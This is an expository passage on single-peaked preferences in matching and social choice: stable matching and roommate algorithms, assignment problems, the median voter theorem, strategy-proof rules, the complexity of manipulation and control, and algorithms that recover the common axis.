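# Single-peaked preferences and matching: when a common order makes assignment problems easy to compute

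## Matching problems and which of them are hard

Matching theory, a field of economics and computer science, studies how to assign people with different preferences to things or to one another. Standard cases include assigning pupils to schools, medical graduates to hospitals, and students to shared rooms. For some of these problems, a computer can find a best answer quickly whatever people's preferences are. For others, no known method is fast on every input, so researchers look for patterns in preferences that a fast method could use.

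Single-peakedness is a regularity in preferences that comes from voting theory. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on one line so that each person likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. People choosing a room temperature plausibly have such preferences. How much the condition helps with matching depends on the matching problem and on how hard that problem is without it.

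The people in these problems are called agents, and the things they receive are called items. An agent's preferences can be given as a ranking or as scores. A ranking lists the options from best to worst but doesn't show how much better one is than another. Scores give each option a number that can be added to others and compared in size, and they also determine a ranking. A ranking is strict if it has no ties, and incomplete if it leaves out options the agent would never accept. The list of all agents' preferences is called the profile.

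### Five models

In the simplest model, each agent receives one item and no two agents receive the same one, as when four workers take four different jobs. Only the workers' scores or rankings of the jobs matter, because the jobs have no preferences over workers.

In a housing market, each agent starts with an item, by convention called a house, and trades only if the trade leaves them no worse off. For example, three tenants who would each rather live in one of the others' flats form a small housing market.

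In a two-sided market, both sides have preferences. In college admissions, for example, applicants rank colleges and colleges rank applicants. Gale and Shapley (1962) set out to solve this problem in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, starting with a simpler case in which n men and n women each rank the other side and everyone marries one person.

In the roommates model, from the same article, an even number of students in a single pool must divide into pairs. Each student ranks all the others.

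In the fifth model, many agents can share an item, but each item used has a fixed cost. *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (Ben-Porat, Keinan and Torkan, 2026) describes a content platform that decides each day which creators to commission. Each creator has a price, the platform has a budget, and once the platform has paid for a piece of content, it can show it to any number of users at no further cost. There are K items with costs c₁, …, c_K and a budget B. An assignment π gives each user u one item π(u), and the total cost of the items assigned to at least one user must not exceed B.

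### What counts as a good matching

When both parties to a match have preferences, the matching is usually required to be stable. A blocking pair is two agents who both prefer each other to their current partners. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody would rather be alone. Stability matters in practice because a blocking pair can abandon the organiser's plan and do better by matching with each other.

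A matching can be stable even if many people are disappointed with it. Gale and Shapley give an example with three men and three women in which every man's first choice ranks him last. Of the six possible sets of marriages, three are stable. One gives every man his first choice and every woman her last, and it is stable because no man wants to leave. Another does the reverse. In the third, everyone gets their second choice.

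Items have no preferences, so assignments of items need other standards. An assignment is Pareto-optimal if no change to it would help one agent without hurting another. Its welfare is Σ θ(u, π(u)), the sum over all agents u of the score θ(u, π(u)) that u gives to the item π(u) they receive. An assignment with the highest possible welfare is always Pareto-optimal, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum. But a Pareto-optimal assignment may not have the highest possible welfare. Suppose Ann scores a flat near the station 10 and a flat by the park 9, while Ben scores them 8 and 1. Giving Ann the station flat and Ben the park flat is Pareto-optimal, since any change would hurt Ann, but welfare is only 11. Swapping the flats raises it to 17. Adding the scores assumes that a point of Ann's is worth the same as a point of Ben's, and whether Ann should consider the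 swap an improvement depends on that assumption.

The remaining question is how long it takes to find a matching that meets one of these standards. Checking every possibility is impractical even at modest sizes, because twenty agents and twenty items allow about 2.4 billion billion one-to-one assignments. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A running time of O(n²) means at most some constant times n² steps, and for twenty agents n² is 400.

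NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and computer scientists generally believe that no such algorithm exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case over all inputs, so an NP-hard problem can have large families of easy inputs. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) calls such families "islands of tractability", and researchers have looked for them among single-peaked profiles.

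### What is easy with no structure at all

Gale and Shapley proved that every two-sided market of this kind has a stable matching, and their proof gives a procedure for finding one, now known as deferred acceptance. Each man proposes to his favourite woman. Each woman with several proposals rejects all but the best and keeps that man waiting without accepting him. The rejected men propose to their next choices, each woman again keeps the best offer she has seen, and so on until every woman has had a proposal. Then each woman marries the man she has kept waiting. Since no man proposes to the same woman twice, the procedure ends after at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds for n couples, or 9,802 rounds for a hundred couples.

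The resulting matching must be stable. If John prefers Mary to his wife, he proposed to Mary earlier and she turned him down for someone she liked better. After that, she only switched to men she liked even more, so she prefers her husband to John, and they are not a blocking pair.

This matching is also the best stable matching for every man. Call a woman possible for a man if some stable matching pairs them, and suppose that so far no man has been rejected by a woman who was possible for him. Now Mary rejects John in favour of Peter. Every woman Peter likes better than Mary has already rejected him, so by assumption none of them was possible for him. A stable matching that paired Mary with John would therefore leave Peter with someone he likes less than Mary, and Peter and Mary would block it. So Mary was not possible for John either, and the procedure never leads a woman to reject a man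 for whom she was possible. If the women propose instead, the result is the best stable matching for every woman.

In the roommates model, a stable matching may not exist. Gale and Shapley's example has four students: the first likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three put the fourth last. Whoever is paired with the fourth student prefers both of the others, and one of those two prefers that student to their current roommate. Any general method must therefore be able to report that no stable matching exists. Donald Knuth asked for an efficient method and suggested that the problem might be NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and in NP. Irving (1985), in *An Efficient Algorithm for the "Stable Roommates" Problem*, gave one that takes O(n²) time when rankings are strict.

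Irving's algorithm has two phases. The first resembles deferred acceptance within one pool, with everyone both making proposals and holding the best one they receive. If all the others reject someone, no stable matching exists. Otherwise each person crosses off everyone they like less than the person whose proposal they hold, and is crossed off those people's lists in turn. In one of Irving's examples, with six people, this leaves persons 1 and 6 with only each other, while persons 2 to 5 still have two or three candidates each.

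The second phase looks for a cycle of people in which each person's second choice is the next person's first choice. In the example, person 3 has 5 first and 2 second, and person 4 has 2 first and 5 second. Irving proved that a stable matching within the remaining lists gives either everyone in such a cycle their first choice or no one, and that if a stable matching gives everyone in the cycle their first choice, there is another that gives it to no one. So the algorithm can rule out all these first choices and still find a stable matching if one exists. Person 5 rejects 3, person 2 rejects 4, and the lists shrink to the stable matching 1–6, 2–3, 4–5. Other inputs may require many such cycles, and if a list becomes empty, no stable matching exists.

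The third easy problem is to find the assignment with the highest welfare when agents score the items and each agent gets one item. *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (Kuhn, 1955) gives an algorithm that works for any table of positive whole-number scores. The algorithm gives each agent and each item a number so that, for every agent and item, the two numbers add up to at least the agent's score for the item. An assignment of n agents to n items uses each agent and each item once, so its welfare is at most the total of all these numbers. If an assignment's welfare equals that total, no other assignment has higher welfare.

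The method starts each agent's number at their highest score and each item's at zero, and marks the pairs whose two numbers add up exactly to the score. It stops when the marked pairs allow everyone to have a different item. Until then, some group of agents has marked pairs only with a smaller group of items. The method lowers each of those agents' numbers by one and raises each of those items' numbers by one, so the total falls. For Ann and Ben, the numbers begin at 10 and 8, a total of 18, and both have a marked pair only with the station flat. After one adjustment, Ann's number is 9, Ben's is 7 and the station flat's is 1, a total of 17. Ann now also has a marked pair with the park flat, so she takes it and Ben takes the station flat. Their scores sum to 17.

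This argument does not rely on any pattern in the scores, so one-to-one welfare maximisation is easy for every profile, single-peaked or not. Modern versions of the method take O(mn + n² log n) time, where m is the number of permitted pairs. This is roughly n³ when every agent may take every item.

The problem stays easy if the organiser may match only a limited number of pairs, say because there is money for only s salaries. *A Weight-Scaling Algorithm for Min-Cost Imperfect Matchings in Bipartite Graphs* (Ramshaw and Tarjan, 2012) models this as a network flow problem. Arcs run from a source to every agent, from each agent to the items they may take, and from every item to a sink. Each arc carries at most one unit. An arc from an agent to an item has a cost equal to minus the agent's score, so that low cost means high welfare, and all other arcs cost zero. A matching of s pairs then corresponds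 to a flow of s whole units, and the best such matching to a minimum-cost flow, which well-known algorithms find in polynomial time. The cap fixes only the total flow, and the cost of each pair still does not depend on which other pairs are chosen. If the limit is "at most s", one can solve the problem for each size up to s and keep the best answer.

The Hungarian method also extends to matchings of a fixed size s, in time O(ms + s² log r), where r is the size of the smaller side. Ramshaw and Tarjan point out, however, that a variant that searches from one unmatched agent at a time can return a partial matching that does not have minimum cost, even though it solves the full problem correctly.

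### What is hard

A budget for opening shared items behaves very differently from a cap on items that each serve one agent. When each agent has their own item, the number of items in use equals the number of pairs. When agents share, opening one item can change every agent's best choice, and the item's value depends on what else is open. For example, two creators who please the same audience are worth little more together than either is alone. The total therefore no longer splits into separate contributions from pairs, and the network method does not apply. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that for general scores it is NP-hard even to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible welfare.

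Ties also make the roommates problem harder. In a two-sided market with ties, a stable matching always exists, because one can break the ties arbitrarily and run deferred acceptance. In the roommates problem, one way of breaking the ties may allow a stable matching while another does not, and the number of ways grows exponentially. *Computational Complexity of Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates and Their Variants* (Chen, 2019), an overview of such results, lists the problem as NP-hard even when everyone ranks everyone else.

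Finding a fair assignment can also be hard. An agent is envious if they prefer another agent's item to their own. When there are more items than agents, the organiser must choose which items to leave out, and minimising the number of envious agents is NP-hard in general.

Small changes in the objective can affect how hard a problem is as much as changes in the model. In a two-sided market with strict rankings, a stable matching is easy to find. Chen reports that finding the stable matching with the best total rank takes O(n⁴) time, but finding the one that treats the two sides most equally is NP-hard.

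Any algorithm that works for all preference profiles also works for single-peaked ones, so if a problem can already be solved in polynomial time, the restriction can at most allow a faster polynomial algorithm. Larger computational gains are possible only for problems that are hard in general, such as those involving budgets, roommates with ties, or envy, and the restriction is not guaranteed to make each of these easier.

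The restriction can matter even for problems that were already easy to compute. Elkind and colleagues report that if roommates have single-peaked preferences and each agent's peak is their own place on the line, a stable matching always exists and, without ties, is unique. The restriction can also allow more strategy-proof rules, under which no agent ever gains by misreporting preferences. In housing markets with unrestricted strict preferences, exactly one strategy-proof rule is Pareto-optimal and never leaves an agent worse off than with the house they brought, but other rules also meet these conditions when preferences are single-peaked.

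## What single-peaked means and what it does for voting

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 to study committees that decide by majority vote. Committees often vote on a quantity, such as a tax rate or a budget, and Black expected members' preferences over it to be single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues write that it would be surprising if a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% ranked 70% second and 40% third.

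### Three versions of the definition

Suppose some flatmates must agree on a thermostat setting of 16, 18, 20, 22 or 24 degrees. The axis is the common left-to-right order of the options, here from coldest to warmest, and each person's peak is their favourite setting. For now, all rankings are strict.

Under Black's definition, a ranking is single-peaked on an axis if the agent prefers b to a whenever b lies between the peak (the agent's top choice) and a. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent compares options on opposite sides of the peak, so someone whose peak is 20 may prefer 16 to 22 or 22 to 16. A profile is single-peaked if every agent's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis.

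Under Kenneth Arrow's 1951 definition, which does not refer to a peak, a ranking is single-peaked if it has no valley. A valley is three options a, b and c, in axis order, where the agent likes b less than both a and c.

Equivalently, a ranking is single-peaked if, for every k, its top k options form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

The ranking 20, 18, 16, 22, 24 is single-peaked because its top options never leave a gap. The top two are 18 and 20, the top three run from 16 to 20, and the top four run from 16 to 22. The ranking 20, 24, 22, 18, 16 is not single-peaked, because its top two options are 20 and 24, with 22 missing between them. It also has a valley at 22 and violates Black's definition, since 22 lies between the peak at 20 and 24 but ranks below 24.

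The three versions always agree. Elkind and colleagues prove this by going round in a circle:

- Black's definition rules out valleys. Suppose an agent prefers both a and c to b, which lies between them. Then b is not the peak. If the peak is to the left of b, then b lies between the peak and c, so the agent should prefer b to c. If the peak is to the right of b, the agent should prefer b to a. Either way there is a contradiction.
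- Having no valleys implies contiguity. If some top set has a gap, it contains two options d and f but not some option e between them. The agent prefers everything in the set to everything outside it, so d, e and f form a valley.
- Contiguity implies Black's definition. Let b lie between the peak and a, and cut the ranking off just below a. The set above the cut contains the peak and a, so by contiguity it also contains b. Since a is the lowest option in the set, the agent prefers b to a.

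Checking triples of neighbouring options is enough to tell whether an agent's preferences contain a valley. Suppose a, b and c form a valley and another option x lies between a and b. If the agent prefers x to b, then x, b and c form a narrower valley. If the agent prefers b to x, then a, x and b do, because the agent also prefers a to b. The same argument works for an option between b and c. Repeating it shrinks the valley until its three options are neighbours. With 20 options there are 1,140 triples but only 18 triples of neighbours.

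The condition excludes most rankings. By contiguity, the option ranked last must be at one end of the axis. With that option removed, the option ranked second to last must be at one end of what is left, and so on until one option remains. Each of these m − 1 steps is a choice between two options, so an axis of m options has 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings out of m! in all. For five options this is 16 out of 120, and for ten it is 512 out of about 3.6 million.

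Any one ranking, though, is single-peaked on the axis that lists the options in that ranking's order. Single-peakedness restricts a group's preferences only because everyone's ranking must be single-peaked on the same axis.

### Patterns that rule out every axis

One can show that a profile is single-peaked by producing an axis, and that it isn't by finding one of two small patterns. Ballester and Haeringer proved in 2011 that every profile that isn't single-peaked contains at least one of these patterns, so there is no need to try every possible axis. *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* (2018) calls the patterns worst-diverse configurations and α-configurations.

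In a worst-diverse configuration, three agents each rank a different one of three options last. One of these options must lie between the other two on the axis, and the agent who ranks it last then has a valley. So in a single-peaked profile, only the two ends of the axis can come last in anyone's full ranking. If three different options come last in the agents' full rankings, the profile is not single-peaked.

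An α-configuration has two agents and four options. One agent prefers a and d to b, and b to c. The other prefers c and d to b, and b to a. Among these four options, the first agent ranks c last and the second ranks a last, so a single-peaked order would need a and c at the two ends. But the first agent has a valley at b if the order is a, b, d, c, and the second has one there if it is a, d, b, c.

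This pattern can arise naturally. Let a be a left-wing candidate, c a right-wing candidate, d a popular centrist and b an incompetent centrist. A left-wing voter may prefer both a and d to b, and b to c, while a right-wing voter may prefer both c and d to b, and b to a. Both voters are thinking about left and right, but because they also agree about competence, no axis makes both of their rankings single-peaked.

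The arguments above show that a profile with either pattern isn't single-peaked. To prove that every profile with neither pattern is single-peaked, Elkind and colleagues run an algorithm that builds an axis from the ends inwards, and show that whenever it fails, the rankings that caused the failure contain one of the patterns. Up to renaming the options and reordering the agents, the two patterns give five small profiles. A computer can therefore test any profile in polynomial time by checking every set of three agents and three options and every set of two agents and four options. Faster methods exist, and they also find the axis.

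### Ties and scores

If agents may be indifferent between options, the definitions of single-peakedness no longer agree. *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* (Fitzsimmons, 2014) compares several ways of extending them. Black's definition requires a single favourite and a strict decline on each side, so an agent can be indifferent only between an option to the left of the peak and one to the right. Single-plateaued preferences also allow neighbouring options to tie for first place. The most permissive version allows any ranking whose ties can be broken to make it single-peaked, or equivalently, any ranking with no valley.

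Ties also make the shortcut of checking only neighbours unreliable. Suppose an agent gives four options, in axis order, the scores 2, 1, 1 and 2. No three neighbouring options form a valley, because each such triple contains both middle options, which tie. But the first, second and fourth options do form one.

For numerical scores, the no-valley condition is that θ(u, b) is at least as large as the smaller of θ(u, a) and θ(u, c) whenever b lies between a and c. This restricts only the order of an agent's scores, so they may drop by 1 at one step away from the peak and by 50 at the next. An agent who only approves or disapproves of each option has just two scores, and the condition requires the approved options to form an unbroken stretch.

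The sum of single-peaked scores may not be single-peaked. Suppose one agent scores three options, in order, as 10, 1 and 0, and another scores them as 0, 1 and 10. Both sets of scores are single-peaked, but the totals are 10, 2 and 10, so anyone who wants to maximise welfare can't treat the group as one agent with a single peak. Scores are also often estimates, and a small error can create a shallow valley in preferences that are really single-peaked, which is a reason to measure how deep the valleys are.

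### Distance on a line

Preferences are one-dimensional Euclidean if every agent and every option can be given a position on a line so that each agent prefers nearer options to farther ones. Such preferences are always single-peaked, because the options nearest to an agent form an unbroken stretch of the line, but some single-peaked preferences are not Euclidean.

Not all single-peaked preferences are Euclidean. Suppose four flatmates rank the settings 16, 18, 20 and 22. Two rank 18 first and 20 second, and the other two rank 20 first and 18 second. In each pair, one flatmate ranks 16 third and 22 last, and the other does the reverse. All four rankings satisfy contiguity. If the preferences were Euclidean, each flatmate would have a position on the line and prefer nearer settings. Their preference between 18 and 20 would then depend only on which side of the midpoint between those settings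 they were on, and likewise for 16 and 22. Two midpoints divide a line into at most three parts, and everyone in the same part agrees on both comparisons. The four flatmates have four different combinations of preferences, so at least one of them cannot be placed on the line. This is true wherever the settings are placed, because the argument does not depend on their positions.

This profile is also not single-crossing. A profile is single-crossing if the agents, rather than the options, can be lined up so that the preference between any two options switches at most once along the line. Euclidean preferences always satisfy this condition, because the switch comes at the midpoint between the two options. But a profile can be both single-peaked and single-crossing without being Euclidean, as Elkind and colleagues show with an example of three agents and six options. If the profile were Euclidean,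 each agent's ranking would force their position to lie above one midpoint and below another. Adding the three pairs of inequalities would then make half the sum of the six options' positions smaller than itself, which is impossible.

*The one-dimensional Euclidean domain* (2015) shows that no finite list of forbidden patterns characterizes Euclidean preferences. For any number n of agents, the proof constructs a profile with n pairs of options. Each agent's ranking forces one pair to lie closer together than the next, and the last agent's ranking forces the last pair to lie closer together than the first. These requirements can't all hold, so the profile isn't Euclidean, but removing any one agent makes the rest Euclidean. For any finite list, some profile of this kind is too large to be on the list and contains no pattern that is.

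A guarantee proved for single-peaked preferences therefore covers Euclidean ones, but a guarantee proved for Euclidean preferences may not extend to all single-peaked ones.

### Majority voting

In voting, the agents are voters and the group picks one option for everybody. With two options, majority rule is the obvious method. With three or more, one can compare the options two at a time, but the results may not fit together. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

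| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Voter 2 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Voter 3 | 22 | 18 | 20 |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer 18 to 20, voters 1 and 2 prefer 20 to 22, and voters 2 and 3 prefer 22 to 18. Whichever setting the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. On the temperature axis, voter 3 has a valley at 20. Reordering the axis would only give another voter a valley, since each option is somebody's last choice, as in a worst-diverse configuration.

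Black's main result, the median voter theorem, is that this never happens with single-peaked preferences. Suppose first that the number of voters is odd, and let c be the peak of the middle voter when voters are ordered by their peaks. Compare c with any option a to its left. The middle voter prefers c, and so does every voter whose peak is further right, because c lies between their peak and a. Together they are a majority. The mirror image of this argument covers options to the right of c, so c beats every other option, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Vlek summarises the theorem in *Duncan Black* by saying that the committee adopts the median motion.

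For example, if five flatmates have peaks at 16, 16, 20, 22 and 24, then 20 wins, whatever the rest of their rankings. With an even number of voters there are two middle peaks, and neither these peaks nor any option between them loses to any other option. If six voters have peaks at 16, 16, 18, 22, 22 and 24, the settings 18, 20 and 22 are all undefeated, even though 20 is nobody's favourite.

With an odd number of voters, majority votes also rank the remaining options consistently. Majority preference is transitive: if a majority prefers x to y and a majority prefers y to z, then a majority prefers x to z. To see why, suppose three options formed a cycle, and let b be the one between the other two on the axis. In the cycle, one of those two, say a, beats b, and the other, c, beats a. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one voter, so somebody prefers c to a and a to b. That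 voter likes both a and c better than b, which is a valley that single-peaked preferences rule out.

The resulting majority ranking is itself single-peaked on the same axis, but it may not match any voter's ranking. Elkind and colleagues give an example with axis a, b, c, d and three voters whose rankings are a > b > c > d, b > c > d > a, and c > b > a > d. The majority ranking is b > c > a > d, which none of the three voters has. This can happen because a different voter may be in the middle for each comparison among the options below the winner.

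With an even number of voters, strict majorities still can't form a cycle, but ties need not be transitive. If two voters rank three options in the order b, a, c and two rank them in the order c, b, a, then a ties with c and c ties with b, although all four voters prefer b to a.

Indifference within a voter's own ranking can cause a more serious problem, a majority cycle. In an example that Fitzsimmons takes from Fishburn, the axis is a, b, c. One voter ranks the options b, a, c, two rank them c, b, a, and two put a first and are indifferent between b and c. None of these rankings has a valley. But a beats c by three votes to two, c beats b by two votes to one with two abstentions, and b beats a by three to two. The cycle arises because the two indifferent voters tie b and c, which are on the same side of their peak. Black's definition doesn't allow that tie, and Fitzsimmons notes that majority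 cycles do not occur under it or under the single-plateaued definition.

### Rules that reward honesty

Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if there are three or more options, voters can rank them in any order, and every option can win, then the only strategy-proof voting rules are dictatorships, in which one voter's favourite always wins. When preferences are single-peaked, much better strategy-proof rules exist.

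Under the simplest rule, all voters report their peaks and the median wins. The voter whose peak is the median has nothing to gain from lying. If a voter's peak is to the left of the median, reporting any other point on that side leaves the median where it is. Reporting a point to the right of the median either changes nothing or moves the outcome further right, which is worse for this voter. The same reasoning applies in reverse to voters on the right.

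The average doesn't have this property. If three flatmates want 18, 20 and 25 degrees, the average is 21, and the one who wants 18 can bring it down to 20 by asking for 15.

The median isn't the only strategy-proof rule. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules of this kind that treat voters alike and are Pareto-optimal. With n voters and a fixed axis, each such rule picks

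median(p₁, …, pₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

where p₁, …, pₙ are the voters' reported peaks and α₁, …, αₙ₋₁ are points on the axis that the designer chooses in advance. One can think of the fixed points as the votes of n − 1 "phantom" voters who never change their minds. Since nobody can influence the phantoms, the argument for the ordinary median also shows that these rules are strategy-proof. Moulin proved the harder part, that there are no others.

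If all the phantoms are at the left end of the axis, the rule always picks the leftmost reported peak. If n is odd, putting half of them at each end gives the ordinary median. The phantoms can also produce compromises. For example, if three voters have peaks at 16, 22 and 24, and the phantoms are at 18 and 20, the outcome is 20. With the phantoms numbered from left to right, αᵢ is the outcome when i voters report the right end of the axis as their peak and everyone else reports the left end. Once the designer has chosen the outcomes for these extreme cases, strategy-proofness determines the outcome for every other set of reported peaks.

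The rule uses n − 1 phantoms so that n voters who agree always outnumber them. With n + 1 phantoms, the designer could put them all on one option, which would then win however people voted. Such a rule is strategy-proof but not Pareto-optimal.

Moulin assumed that voters report only their peaks. According to Elkind and colleagues, later work showed that this assumption is unnecessary, because any strategy-proof rule under which every option can win depends only on the peaks. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results for options that form any subset of the real line, so the results apply to a list of five settings as well as to a continuous dial.

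The theorem depends on everyone knowing the axis in advance and on voters having to submit rankings that fit it. If the organiser worked out the axis from the submitted rankings, a voter might be able to change the axis.

### Voting rules that are hard to compute

Some voting rules are attractive in theory but hard to carry out. In 1876 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed scoring each option by the fewest swaps of neighbouring options in the voters' rankings that would make it a Condorcet winner. The option with the lowest score wins. The Young rule counts the fewest voters one would have to remove to leave the option undefeated. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, added up over all voters. When voters can rank the options in any order, deciding whether a given option wins is NP-hard under all three rules.

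If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, all three rules are easy to compute. By the median voter theorem, there is always a Condorcet winner, and all three rules elect it. The Kemeny ranking is the majority ranking, which sides with the larger group of voters on every pair of options. This ranking exists because majority preference is transitive, and no other ranking can agree with more voters on any pair. A computer can find the winner and the ranking by counting votes for each pair, without knowing the axis.

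With an even number of voters, the winners under the Young and Kemeny rules are exactly the undefeated options, but the Dodgson rule may elect only some of them. Elkind and colleagues describe a polynomial-time algorithm for the Dodgson rule, which works because the fewest swaps needed can always be made by changing at most two voters' rankings.

The problem of computing any option's Dodgson score, not just finding the winner, remained open for longer. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) gives a polynomial-time method and explains that the problem is difficult because the rankings may no longer be single-peaked after some swaps, so the calculation can't rely on that condition throughout.

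Some of these results can fail when the options are arranged in a tree instead of on a line. Preferences are single-peaked on a tree if each agent's top sets are connected. With an odd number of voters, there is still always a Condorcet winner, but majority preference may not be transitive, and finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard again. To see why, take any profile and add a new option that everyone ranks first. The result is single-peaked on a star, with the new option at the centre and every other option attached only to it. The star doesn't restrict how voters rank the old options, so finding a Kemeny ranking is as hard as it is for unrestricted preferences.

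Some rules that elect a committee instead of a single option also become easier to compute on a line.

### Manipulation and control

Most voting rules are open to manipulation, but some researchers have taken comfort in results showing that a successful manipulation can be NP-hard to find. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) shows that single-peaked preferences often remove this protection by making manipulations easier to compute.

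Manipulation and control are two kinds of interference in elections. In manipulation, a coalition of voters misreports its preferences to make a chosen candidate win. In control, the election's organiser adds or removes voters or candidates.

Under plurality rule, where each voter gives one point to their favourite, control by adding or deleting candidates is NP-hard in general. A new candidate can take points from any other candidate, so the organiser has to consider combinations. When preferences are single-peaked along a line, a new candidate can take points only from the nearest candidate on each side, because any voter whose favourite is further away prefers one of these neighbours to the newcomer. The organiser can therefore work along the line, tracking only a few neighbouring candidates at a time, and finish in polynomial time. Faliszewski and colleagues find polynomial-time methods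 for all six forms of candidate control they consider under plurality, and for adding and deleting voters under approval voting, where a voter may approve of any number of candidates. These were the only forms of adding and deleting known to be NP-hard for the two rules.

Single-peaked preferences make manipulation easier to compute in some cases but not in others. In these results, voters have weights, as shareholders do, and the manipulating coalition knows how everybody else will vote. Under the Borda rule with three candidates, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, manipulation is NP-hard in general but easy when preferences are single-peaked. With four candidates, it is NP-hard even when preferences are single-peaked.

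The oddest case is 3-veto, a rule under which each voter gives no points to their bottom three candidates and one point to each of the others. When preferences are single-peaked, manipulation is easy with three or four candidates, NP-hard with five, and easy again with six or more.

With five candidates, each voter gives a point to their top two. Let the axis be c, a, p, b, d, and suppose the coalition wants p to win. There are two other voters, each with weight K. One gives points to c and a, and the other to d and b. The coalition's weights add up to 2K, so p can get at most 2K points. By contiguity, any member who gives a point to p must give the other to a or b, each of which already has K. For p to finish at least level with both, all the members must support p and divide their other points so that a and b get exactly K more each. They can do this only if the coalition's weights can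 be split into two groups with equal totals, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is a standard NP-complete problem.

With seven or more candidates, each voter gives points to more than half of them. These candidates form an unbroken stretch of the axis that always includes the middle, so a candidate in the middle gets a point from every voter. The coalition's candidate can win only by matching that score, so the coalition just has to check whether every voter outside it gave that candidate a point. The argument for six candidates is slightly different.

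When an electorate is single-peaked, no voter can gain by lying under the median rule, which is an argument for using it. Faliszewski and colleagues reply that real electorates usually have to use a rule fixed in advance, and that even a rule voters can't manipulate may still be open to control by the organiser. They also call single-peakedness "a widely studied but extreme model", since even in a society focused on one issue a few mavericks may care about something else.

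Where single-peaked preferences make manipulation easy to compute, the protection lost was already limited. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a coalition might often have found a successful manipulation anyway. A fast algorithm is also of little use to a coalition that doesn't know how others will vote.

Faliszewski and colleagues also construct a case in which the restriction makes manipulation harder. Under their artificial rule, every candidate wins if the votes are not single-peaked, so with unrestricted preferences three manipulators can always succeed by casting votes that fit no common axis. If their votes must be single-peaked, deciding whether they can succeed is NP-complete. The restriction can make the problem harder because it applies to the manipulators' votes, which the algorithm has to find, as well as to its input. If it applied only to the input, an algorithm for all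 profiles would still work.

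## Finding the axis and measuring valley depth

Algorithms for single-peaked preferences often need the axis as part of their input. For thermostat settings, the axis is obviously temperature, but people's preferences over flats, songs or job applicants may follow a common order that nobody has written down. Trying every possible axis soon becomes impractical, because even ten options have 1,814,400 possible axes, counting an axis and its reverse as one.

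*Single-peaked consistency and its complexity* (Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, 2008) gives two reasons to look for an unknown axis. An organiser who expects single-peaked preferences can learn the axis from a small sample of rankings, and one who is unsure can use a few rankings to test whether preferences are single-peaked. The test is informative because an axis rarely exists by chance. With K options, each of the K! orders fits a random ranking with probability 2^(K−1)/K!. The probability that some order fits the random rankings of n independent agents is therefore at most K! × (2^(K−1)/K!)^n. For ten agents and five options, this bound is about 1 in 4.7 million. Real people's preferences are seldom independent, so an axis that fits all of them is less surprising than this figure suggests.

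### Turning rankings into a matrix

According to Elkind and colleagues, Bartholdi and Trick published the first polynomial-time method for finding an axis in 1986, in an article about stable matching. The method relies on the fact that, on a correct axis, each agent's top k options are next to each other for every k. These sets can be written as a table with one column for each option and one row for each agent and each k. An entry is 1 if the option is among that agent's top k, and 0 otherwise. An axis is then an order of the columns that makes the ones in every row consecutive. A table with such an order has the consecutive ones property, and Fulkerson and Gross had already shown in 1965 how to test for it in polynomial time.

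Suppose three tenants rank five flats, in an example from Elkind and colleagues:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant 1 | e | d | b | c | a |
| Tenant 2 | e | d | c | b | a |
| Tenant 3 | d | e | c | a | b |

Single flats and the full set of five are always unbroken, so only five different top sets matter. With the columns in alphabetical order, the row for {b, d, e} is 0 1 0 1 1, which has a gap at c. The order a, c, d, e, b leaves no gaps:

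| Top set | a | c | d | e | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {d, e} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {b, d, e} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {c, d, e} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {b, c, d, e} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {a, c, d, e} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One can find such an order with a PQ-tree, a data structure that Booth and Lueker introduced in 1976. Its leaves are the options, and each branching point is either a P-node, whose branches may appear in any order, or a Q-node, whose branches may appear only in the given order or its reverse. The tree represents every order of the leaves that these rearrangements can produce.

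At the start, a single P-node holds all five flats, so all 120 orders are possible. Each row of the table then narrows the tree to the orders that keep that row's ones together:

- {d, e} makes d and e a block, which leaves 48 orders.
- {b, d, e} puts b on one side of that block, which leaves 24.
- {c, d, e} puts c beside the block too. Since b occupies one side, c takes the other, and b, the block and c become the branches of a Q-node. This leaves 8 orders.
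- {b, c, d, e} changes nothing, because these four flats are already together.
- {a, c, d, e} puts a next to c, which leaves 4 orders: a, c, d, e, b; a, c, e, d, b; and the reverse of each.

If a row ruled out every remaining order, the profile would not be single-peaked. For n agents and K options, the table has about nK rows of K entries each, and the whole method takes O(K²n) time.

### Building the axis from its ends

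Escoffier and colleagues give a faster method that doesn't need the table. It starts from the fact that any option an agent ranks last must be at an end of the axis. Tenants 1 and 2 rank a last and tenant 3 ranks b last, so a and b go at the two ends. Either can go on the left, because reversing an axis doesn't affect whether preferences are single-peaked.

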